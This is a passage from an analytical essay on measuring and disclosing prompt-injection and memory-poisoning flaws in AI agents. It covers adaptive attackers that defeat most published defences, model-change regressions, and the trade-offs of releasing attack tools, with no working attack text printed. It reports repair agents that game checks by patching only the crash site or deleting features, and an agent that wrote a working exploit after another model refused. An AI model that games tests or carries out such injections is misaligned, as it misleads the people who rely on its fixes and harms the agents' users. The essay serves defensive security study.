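If the attack's true success rate were above about 1%, 300 trials would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials when no attack succeeds, so bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

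The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. As with the 99% filter discussed earlier, limiting attackers to a 1% success rate is a weak guarantee in security.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the shop ran. If it repeated one note 300 times, it learned about that note. If it drew 300 notes from a collection, it bounded the average success rate for that collection:

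average = Σ w(a) × p(a)

Here *w(a)* is how often the test picks attack *a*, and *p(a)* is how often that attack works. An attacker will look for the note with the highest *p(a)* rather than draw notes at random. Suppose one note in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, and a test of 300 random draws has a 97% chance of missing the working note, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time.

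Published results suggest that the assumption of independent attempts fits poorly. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured success rate rises more slowly, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost every attack. A supplier therefore can't calculate the risk from a hundred attempts using only the success rate for one.

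Results from one setting may not apply to another either. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. By the formula above, the upper bound on the success rate there is about 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when attacks came directly through chat and 3.77% when they were hidden in content that an agent processed. Only the second figure is relevant to a shop worried about couriers' notes.

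### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who learns from each failure changes the next trial, so the trials are no longer independent and the formula no longer gives a valid bound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers gave their attackers knowledge of each defence, feedback on their attempts and plenty of computing power, and attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that worked by changing the prompt, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than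 500 people, who defeated the defences in every scenario used for comparison.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, so they did not limit the attacker's resources. Their results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is almost no evidence of how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. They don't show that a casual attacker would succeed against the shop.

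Later work has mostly agreed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack rates on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so it overstates the rate for typical cases. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code held. It examined each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

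Because the attacks were adaptive, it would be wrong to divide 3 by 15,000 and claim a bound of 0.02%. The better reason to trust the check is that it does not depend on persuading a model. It also protects a narrow property, since application code can look for a known secret in a reply much more easily than it can decide whether a summary is misleading.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 report from Google DeepMind, that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks collected from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents share notes as they search. It found successful injections even against models that had done well on public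 benchmarks, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

In Kurakin and colleagues' 100 test scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call. They chose this goal to test whether a model ignores an instruction because it came from the wrong source, rather than because it looks dangerous. A model that relies on instructions looking dangerous would be little help to the shop, since a change of address looks routine. However, some models might follow a harmless instruction and refuse a harmful one, so the results don't translate directly into a rate of real damage. The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so they measured the model and not Google's complete products.

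A supplier whose defence depends on the model should report how hard someone tried to break that defence. "No success in 5,000 attempts by an attacker who knew the design and saw the agent's responses" is more informative than a low success rate for a list of old attacks. Customers can also use this description to judge when the evidence is out of date, which could be the following month if a better attacker appears.

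### When the model changes and the code does not

The shop's agent may depend on a model that another company hosts. If that company replaces the model, the agent may respond differently to the same planted note, even though the shop's code and version number haven't changed. A fix that relied on the old model's behaviour can then stop working.

A newer model can be less safe than an older one in some respects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant in a test. The company traced some of the difference to grading mistakes, but the rest appeared to be a real decline in one category. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. A customer who switched to Mythos 5 from the better of those two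 would have lost some protection on those tasks while gaining it elsewhere.

How much needs retesting after a model is replaced depends on where the fix is. If the program always takes Lena's address from her account, a new model can't change that, although it may write worse plans or complete fewer orders. If the fix is a filter prompt, or a model's trained tendency to ignore instructions in documents, the earlier test results apply only to the old model. In some defences, a language model writes the rules that a strict program enforces, so replacing that model can change the rules.

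The shop can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed model version where its supplier allows this, and by treating a change of model like a change of code. After a change of model, it should repeat all its tests, including the authorised controls, since the new model may use tools differently. It also has to restart the adaptive search rather than just replay old attacks, which may have been tuned to the old model. Outsiders often can't do this. Kurakin and colleagues observe that almost nobody can reproduce earlier adaptive attackers when a new model comes out, because most research teams release neither the code nor the attacking model, for fear of misuse.

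### How patches written by AI fare

AI agents can now write security patches, but they often repair what the test checks and leave the cause in place. The clearest evidence comes from *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers ordinary C and C++ programs, not AI agents.

Each of the 213 tasks gives an agent a program, an input that makes it crash and the tools to rebuild it. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the cause from the report alone. They also moved the flaws into newer versions of each program and altered the surrounding code to prevent agents from reciting fixes they had seen in training. They did this because about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely matched the developers' own.

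A patch counts as a solution only if it stops every related input from causing the same crash and the program still gives correct results on harmless inputs. Like Garware's authorised control, the second test exposes patches that achieve safety by breaking the program.

Across 11 agents, the patches stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so checking only the original crash would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share solved to only 61.5%. Every agent failed to solve the same 67 tasks.

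The most common mistake was to add a check near the crash, as in 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller tests. In one task, another agent avoided an overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed the fuller tests still left part of the cause unrepaired. The overall success rates are probably lower than they would be for everyday flaws, because Shen and colleagues picked flaws whose cause is hard to find, so the gap between stopping the crash and repairing the flaw is the more useful result.

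Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied flaws more like the shop's. They reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found only 41 in which the attack required a language model. For comparison, they kept 75 from the same kind of software in which it did not. They then tested how well 20 combinations of repair agent and model could fix them. A patch had to block several variants of each attack and preserve normal functions.

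On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model and 36.6% of the others. They did worst on flaws in how software displays a model's output, where 15 of the 20 combinations repaired none. No combination repaired more than two of the seven flaws that involved a model choosing tools or filling in their inputs, which is the kind of flaw that matters most to the shop.

Repair agents often tried to fix the problem by filtering the model's output. In one case, a flaw allowed a dangerous operation in database queries written by a model. The agent blocked queries that contained certain words, which also rejected harmless queries. The human developers instead configured the database to refuse the operation. In another case, an agent cleaned the model's output on one route to the screen but missed a second route. The developers cleaned it at the point of display, which every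 route passes through. In both cases, the developers enforced the rule where the action happens, much as CaMeL does when it checks a tool call.

The difference between the two groups of flaws is less certain than it appears from the averages. The developers' own patches for flaws involving a model had a median of 43 changed lines, against 14 for the other flaws, so patch size may explain part of the difference. The gap narrowed when Ma and colleagues adjusted for all the other factors they considered. Several of the models are also well behind current ones, but PatchBench found similar local fixes with much newer models, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

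Asking another AI agent to review a patch may not catch these mistakes. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* and confirmed 170 cases where AI-written code passed its functional tests but was insecure. In nearly half of these cases, the code omitted a necessary security control, and in about three in ten it introduced a new weakness. AI reviewers did not stop the faulty code in the confirmed cases. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so its rates are weak evidence about current systems.

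### What a supplier's claim should contain

Suppose the supplier of the shop's memory software announces a design-level fix for the Dock Road problem, in which a stranger's false address joined Lena's records. The shop would need the following evidence to judge the claim:

1. The invariant, stated so that someone could show it to be false, and the settings under which it holds. "Improved memory security" is too vague to test. "Only a logged-in customer can set the address to which the agent ships" is specific enough.
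2. The component that enforces the invariant, why every path passes through it, and what it trusts. This includes who assigns the labels and whether an operator can switch the check off.
3. The last version known to be affected and the first known to be repaired, along with the model version if the result depends on the model.
4. Tests on both versions. The original trigger has to work on the old version, because otherwise its failure on the new one proves nothing. The supplier should also test every other known path, each with an authorised action that succeeds.
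5. For anything that depends on the model's behaviour, the number of attempts and successes, what the attacker knew, and whether the attacker could adapt.
6. Known gaps, including what customers should do about data stored before the upgrade.

CrewAI's statement about four other flaws, published by CERT/CC, meets some of these requirements. CrewAI says it removed one risky tool completely, which is easy to verify. For the remaining flaws, it says it wrote central checks on file locations and web addresses and applied them in more than 20 tools. The statement names the mechanism and discloses that operators can turn off part of it. But a reader can't tell whether any tool bypasses the checks. The statement also says only that the issues are fixed in "current releases", and the lack of a version number matters after the confusion over CVE-2026-37007.

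Suppliers should also disclose when a test favours their product. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.2 documentation that its prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training and therefore did not measure how the model would handle new attacks. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily have taken a high score as evidence that the model resists prompt injection in general.

A small open-source project doesn't have the resources to run thousands of adaptive attacks on every release. It doesn't need that many if it enforces the invariant in ordinary code. It can instead explain the structure, test the known paths and check the assumptions behind its labels, and most of that evidence will still hold if the model changes. A supplier that relies on a filter has to keep running new tests. In either case, customers can confirm the results only if the supplier releases enough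 detail to repeat the tests, and for some flaws that detail is enough to carry out the attack.

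## Whether publishing attack tools speeds up or undermines repair

Whoever finds a design flaw in an agent has to decide how much to publish, and there are options between saying nothing and releasing a working attack. Customers need detail to check a supplier's fix, but attackers can use the same detail.

### Four things a researcher can publish

Suppose a researcher finds that the shop's memory software lets a stranger's note about Dock Road change where Lena's parcels go. The researcher could publish any of the following:

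| What is published | In the Dock Road case | What the shop gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Outsiders can influence delivery addresses in this product | A reason to switch off automatic booking | A reason to look, and a rough idea where |
| Explanation | The software joins records about a person without checking who wrote them | Enough to choose a workaround and question other suppliers | The idea behind the attack |
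| Harmless test | A script that uses a dummy customer and reports whether the agent would accept the stranger's address | A way to check its own agent before and after an upgrade | A starting point to adapt |
| Attack tool | Software that diverts real customers' parcels | A demanding trial for its defences | The ability to attack without understanding the flaw |

"Proof of concept" can mean a harmless test or something close to an attack tool. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes a method for predicting which vulnerabilities attackers will use, counts proof-of-concept code separately from "weaponized" exploits. It took the proof-of-concept code from a public archive and the weaponized exploits from ready-made attack frameworks such as Metasploit.

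A harmless test is harder to distinguish from a working attack when the target is an agent. With many ordinary bugs, turning a demonstration that crashes a program into an attack that takes it over requires much more work. With an agent, the test and the attack may both be ordinary sentences that differ only in the address they mention. A carelessly designed test of a design flaw, even one meant to be harmless, can therefore reveal most of the attack.

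### The case for publication

The argument for publishing has three premises:

1. Suppliers repair flaws sooner when the public knows about them.
2. Defenders can't protect themselves against a problem they can't reproduce.
3. If no patch is coming, secrecy protects nobody, because attackers can find the flaw themselves while users remain unaware of it.

Each premise supports publishing something different. Putting pressure on the supplier requires disclosing that the flaw exists, with enough evidence that the supplier can't plausibly deny it. Reproduction requires publishing a test. The third premise supports publishing an explanation, provided that users can act on it, for example by taking addresses only from customers' accounts.

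None of this requires a working attack tool. The best argument for releasing one is that customers could run adaptive attacks themselves to check a supplier's figures. They can seldom do this while research teams keep their attack tools private.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2025) takes the third premise further. Suppliers ask researchers to report successful injections privately, which implies that responsible people don't publish them. Bargury replies that prompt injection can't be fixed and that after a supplier blocks one prompt, another that works will appear, often on the same day. Reporting each prompt privately then creates "an illusion of security", because the supplier can call the problem fixed while attackers can still hijack the agent. On this view, an agent's exposure is a trade-off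 between power and risk, and users need to see vivid examples to judge it.

Bargury proposes treating attack prompts like malware. When defenders find a new virus, they quickly share its hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. This comparison supports publication less than it first appears to, because a hash is useless to attackers, while a published prompt is the attack itself. Sharing only a fingerprint of the prompt would also be a poor defence, since an attacker could evade it by changing a few words.

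The more durable part of the proposal is its call for disclosures to concern "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt". An architectural report on the shop's agent would explain that couriers' notes can influence delivery addresses, and the shop could act on that without seeing a note that works as an attack. Bargury also accepts that disclosure helps when a supplier can fix the vulnerability. That exception covers more cases than the essay suggests, because a redesign can protect a narrow agent's delivery addresses even though prompt injection in general remains unsolved.

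### The case against releasing tools

An attack tool lets people with little skill carry out attacks they could never have worked out themselves, such as planting a convincing fact in a graph memory. Defenders benefit from the tool only if they have the time and knowledge to test their systems, and a small company may have neither.

The other objection concerns time. A tool for an ordinary bug loses targets as users install the patch. If an attacker tries each vulnerable installation *a* times a day, and *v(t)* is the share still vulnerable *t* days after release, the expected number of attempts per installation is

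a × ∫ v(t) dt

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a security company's report on a flaw in agent software, gives about 20 days as the median time that organisations take to install a patch. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable installations are patched every 20 days. The average installation is then exposed for 20 / ln 2, or about 29 days. If no patch exists, each installation has been exposed for 365 days after one year, and the total keeps growing. Real attackers don't work at a constant rate, but the comparison shows why releasing the same attack tool can do far more harm when the flaw is in the design and no patch exists.

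The benefits of publishing an attack tool also last longer when the flaw is in the design. A tool for an ordinary bug is of little use soon after the bug is patched, but a tool for a design flaw can test every later version of the product and every new model. This persistence increases both the harm and the benefit of publishing, so it favours publication only where defenders use the tool and have some remedy to apply when a test fails.

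### Why an embargo has no natural end

An embargo is an agreement that normally ends with a patch. The economic model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the embargo's length as a policy choice that affects how quickly the supplier writes the patch and how good it is. In practice the length varies. The pinning flaw in curl took 59 days from report to advisory. The Openwall mailing lists, where open-source developers coordinate security work, allow at most 14 days, according to Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

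An embargo normally ends when the supplier releases a fix, but a design flaw may never get one. The supplier will not write a patch if it considers the behaviour intended. If it adds a filter, it can declare the embargo over while the cause remains. A redesign that removes the cause may take a year or more, and researchers can't reasonably keep quiet for that long about a flaw that customers could work around today.

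A fixed deadline puts pressure on the supplier, but users may be no safer when it expires than when it began. It makes more sense to end the embargo when users can do something to protect themselves or when the supplier declines to act, whichever comes first. OX Security waited 98 days between contacting Anthropic about MCP and publishing. The delay was reasonable for the products that depended on MCP, because their developers had patches to write. It achieved much less for the protocol, because Anthropic didn't plan to change it, and operators could have closed their settings pages to outsiders sooner if they had known of the danger.

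### What studies of ordinary software measured

The evidence that public disclosure speeds up patches is old. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang reached that conclusion by studying vulnerabilities from the early 2000s. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data they had released, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, suppliers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The post suggests that this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers repair those first.

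After adjusting for severity, year and type of supplier, the post estimates that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average, with an effect of about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. However, the post's interpretation seems wrong. Its statistical model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private reports means that those patches came sooner. Either the variable is labelled the wrong way round or the conclusion is backwards. The post also describes the model's quality as "very poor", so the reanalysis doesn't help determine whether publicity speeds up repair.

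The effect on attacks is clearer. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target population. A summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers were more active early on, but each vulnerability was useful to them for less time.

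For bugs, that result can be used to defend full disclosure, since users who patch quickly may face no more attacks overall. This defence is harder to apply to design flaws. Disclosure presumably shortens the time attackers can use a vulnerability because users patch it or learn to block the attack. Without a patch, much of that shortening may never happen, so full disclosure could bring attacks forward without ending them any sooner.

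*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reviews several other measurements, including a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of records from 11 million computers. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and after disclosure their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times. Supporters of publishing can argue that secrecy failed to protect the early victims, while opponents can argue that publication exposed many more people. The sample contains only flaws that attackers already knew about, so it can't show how often attackers independently find a flaw that stays secret.

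Few vulnerabilities have public exploit code. Householder and colleagues, also in that review, found it for 3,164 of 75,807. The code appeared a median of 2 days after disclosure, but a few very late releases raised the mean to 91 days. In the data behind *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, attackers exploited 921 of 25,159 vulnerabilities, or 3.7%.

It is hard to tell whether releasing exploit code causes attacks, because researchers and attackers are both drawn to easily exploited flaws in popular products. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that decoy servers recorded attacks on one network security product within six days of exploit code being released. The timing suggests that the release prompted the attacks, but they might have happened anyway.

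Poor records make the problem worse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy assembled 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and could date a patch for only 15.7%. They also found that one data collector had recorded publications of exploit code as attacks, an error that accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. In the uncorrected data, attacks would have seemed to follow the release of code very closely, because many of the recorded attacks were the releases themselves.

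### Langflow and the value of a small clue

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents. In March 2026 an advisory described a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run their own code on it without logging in. Sysdig set up vulnerable decoy servers within hours and recorded what happened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 17, 20:05 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
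| March 18, 16:04 | First attempted attack on a decoy |
| March 18, 16:39 | Sustained scanning of several decoys begins |
| March 18, 20:55 | One attacker starts extracting server settings, which often contain passwords and keys |

The first attack came about 20 hours after the advisory, before anyone had published exploit code. Sysdig concludes that attackers worked from the advisory, which identified the vulnerable function and explained how it ran code from outside. The first wave appears to have used a public scanning program with a privately written add-on for this flaw.

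Withholding a tool therefore gained defenders less than a day. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on March 25 and gave federal agencies until April 8, 22 days after the advisory, to install the fix. But the attacks were few. Sysdig saw six source addresses in 48 hours and thinks the first four probably belonged to one operator. A public tool might have brought in many more attackers, but we can't tell how many from a case where no tool was public.

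Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that attackers no longer need even an advisory. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes repairing a flaw in a web library that could expose files outside the intended folder. Someone had found the flaw with Claude Fable and reported it privately. Knowing only the general kind of problem, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for more flaws. Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related ones, and the agent built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute.

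Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for other developers to review. About ten minutes later, requests matching the flaw reached Madhavapeddy's own website. The timing suggests that automated systems watch public code for security fixes, and that a "rumour" of a bug is now enough to prompt such requests. If so, an embargo that hides the details but lets the general subject leak would protect very little.

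The experiment with the agent is better evidence for this than the website's log. Scanners routinely try this type of request on web servers, so the timing on a single site could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when given their CVE descriptions and only one (7%) without them. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the experiment isolates the effect of having a description, which the Langflow case can't do.

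For design flaws, Madhavapeddy's argument weakens both sides' case about publishing tools. If a capable attacker needs only a sentence of explanation, a public tool makes that attacker little more dangerous, but the explanation is almost impossible to keep secret. The argument probably holds best for open-source products, because an attacker can have an agent test attacks on a private copy. With a hosted assistant such as Copilot, attackers have to experiment on the supplier's servers, where the supplier may notice them. A tested attack would spare them that risk, so withholding it still has some value.

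### Publication when no patch is coming

The MCP dispute directly tests whether publicity moves a supplier that considers the behaviour intended. Developers generally acted when they had a specific flaw to repair, and several dependent products were fixed, but the owner of the shared design has made no known change to STDIO itself. The product fixes are not clear evidence that publicity works, because OX had first reported those flaws privately. Anthropic also updated its guidance before publication.

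Publishing many flaws together can also reveal patterns that recur across suppliers. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes the Month of AI Bugs, a project that documented more than two dozen vulnerabilities in AI coding assistants during August 2025. In some of the assistants, planted text could steal data without a click, run code or persist in the agent's long-term memory. The researchers found recurring patterns by comparing these cases, which is close to the disclosure of architecture that Bargury wants. Private reports to separate companies could not have provided this, though it doesn't show that suppliers changed those architectures.

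Luo and colleagues openly released ShadowMerge, their attack on graph memory, but the outcome of the release is unknown. No vendor is known to have responded publicly, and no attack is known to have used the code. Mem0's redesign came earlier, so it was not a response.

Luo and colleagues proposed defences but did not measure how well they work. The release could help fill that gap, because other researchers can now test the defences against the original attack instead of a weaker imitation. But the method works much better than older attacks, so it gives attackers more than the general idea of planting a false fact. The paper had already explained much of the method, so the extra harm from releasing the code depends on how many people could use the code but not the explanation.

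The absence of reported attacks is weak reassurance, because a poisoned memory looks much like an ordinary mistake. If someone had used the method on the shop, Lena might have complained about a lost parcel, and the shop might never have checked the agent's memory.

### Harmless tests

Publishing a regression test, which developers rerun to check that an old flaw hasn't returned, is often better than publishing an attack tool. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked for reports to include a proof of concept, tests and proposed patches where possible. These would give open-source maintainers a better starting point than a long description, especially one written by an AI system.

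For a design flaw, such a test can avoid containing an attack. The shop's researcher could put a dummy address directly into a test memory, label it as coming from an outsider, and ask the booking program to use it. If the design is sound, the program should reject the address. The test would also need an authorised address that the program accepts, as in Garware's paired tests. Because the test contains no wording that gets a model to do anything, an attacker would learn little from it beyond the explanation.

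This approach tests whether the program enforces the invariant, but not whether the memory labels real messages correctly. The developers need separate tests for that, again with harmless content. The approach is also of little use for a product that relies on a filter or on the model's training, because that kind of defence depends on resisting persuasion, which can't be tested without persuasive text. A researcher who doubts the supplier's claims about such a product has a stronger reason to share an actual attack, at least with people who can check it independently.

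### Delayed release

A researcher can also publish the explanation at once and hold back the attack code. Code for a patchable bug is naturally released after most users have upgraded, but for a design flaw the researcher could either wait for a redesigned version or set a fixed date. A fixed date is less satisfactory for users, but it stops a supplier from delaying publication forever by never starting the redesign.

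Details of a flaw can leak before it is patched. Willison (2026) reported that exploits for two serious flaws in the PHP programming language were circulating the night before the October 2026 patch because of a leak in the coordinated disclosure process. According to the discoverers' timeline, which Willison reproduces, they reported the flaws on August 24, PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21, and the patch was released on October 21. Nearly half of those 58 days passed before the developers started on a coordinated fix.

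Some maintainers have begun to doubt whether delaying disclosure is worthwhile. In an April 2026 message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. A follow-up on the list in May pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers who seemed to agree.

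Ending an embargo early makes sense for a bug that the maintainers can patch within days, because openness lets more people help. For a design flaw with no workaround, it would inform attackers without giving users a way to protect themselves. But many agent flaws do have a workaround, even if it is as blunt as disconnecting a tool, and a long embargo is then hard to justify.

### Sharing with maintainers first

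Project Glasswing was a large-scale attempt at private sharing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and so in effect a general attack tool. This let defenders search their own code and open-source software before others had comparable tools.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

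Part of that fall comes from the larger total. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so more than doubling the total would by itself cut the exploited share by more than half. The safer conclusion is that the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks. Access was also not the only difference between the groups, since Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk also warns that a supplier's fix doesn't show whether users installed it.

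Privately shared flaws also get fixed only as fast as the people who receive the reports can handle them. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported in May that more than 1,500 critical flaws had been confirmed and almost 100 patched. In a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison (2026), the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

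A design flaw makes this queue harder to manage, because a small patch can't fix the flaw and several suppliers may have to act. Early sharing is most useful if the researcher sends all the suppliers known to use the design the same explanation, a harmless test and a publication date. Otherwise one supplier may announce a redesign, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw in the products of competitors that haven't been told.

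### Claims borrowed from patchable bugs

Evidence from design flaws supports some claims in this debate, though it comes from individual cases. Copilot's history supports Bargury's point that blocking one attack leaves others possible. Comment and Control shows that private reports can lead to payment without any warning to users, and the MCP case shows that publicity may fail to change a shared design.

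Other claims come from bugs that developers could patch. These include the claims that disclosure makes suppliers work faster and that an embargo provides useful time, and the finding that full disclosure makes attacks happen earlier without increasing their total number. The Langflow timeline also concerns a patchable bug. Langflow is agent software, but its flaw let outsiders run code on a server and had an ordinary fix. The timeline is good evidence of how fast attackers read advisories, but much weaker evidence of how they would use an explanation of entity merging.

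No study described here measures whether releasing an attack tool changes how often attackers target a design flaw in agents or how long suppliers take to redesign them. Such a study would need dated records of the release, the first attacks and each supplier's changes, and those records are mostly missing even for ordinary software. Claims that a release like ShadowMerge's forced a repair, or that it helped criminals, are guesses for now.

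With so little evidence, it makes sense to publish the least dangerous material that would achieve the purpose. For the Dock Road flaw, an explanation would let shops protect delivery addresses, and a harmless test would let them check a redesign. A full attack tool would add to these only if the supplier denied that the flaw mattered or claimed that a filter had solved it. Even then, the researcher could first give the tool to an independent tester who would publish the success rate, and release it more widely only if that failed to settle the dispute.
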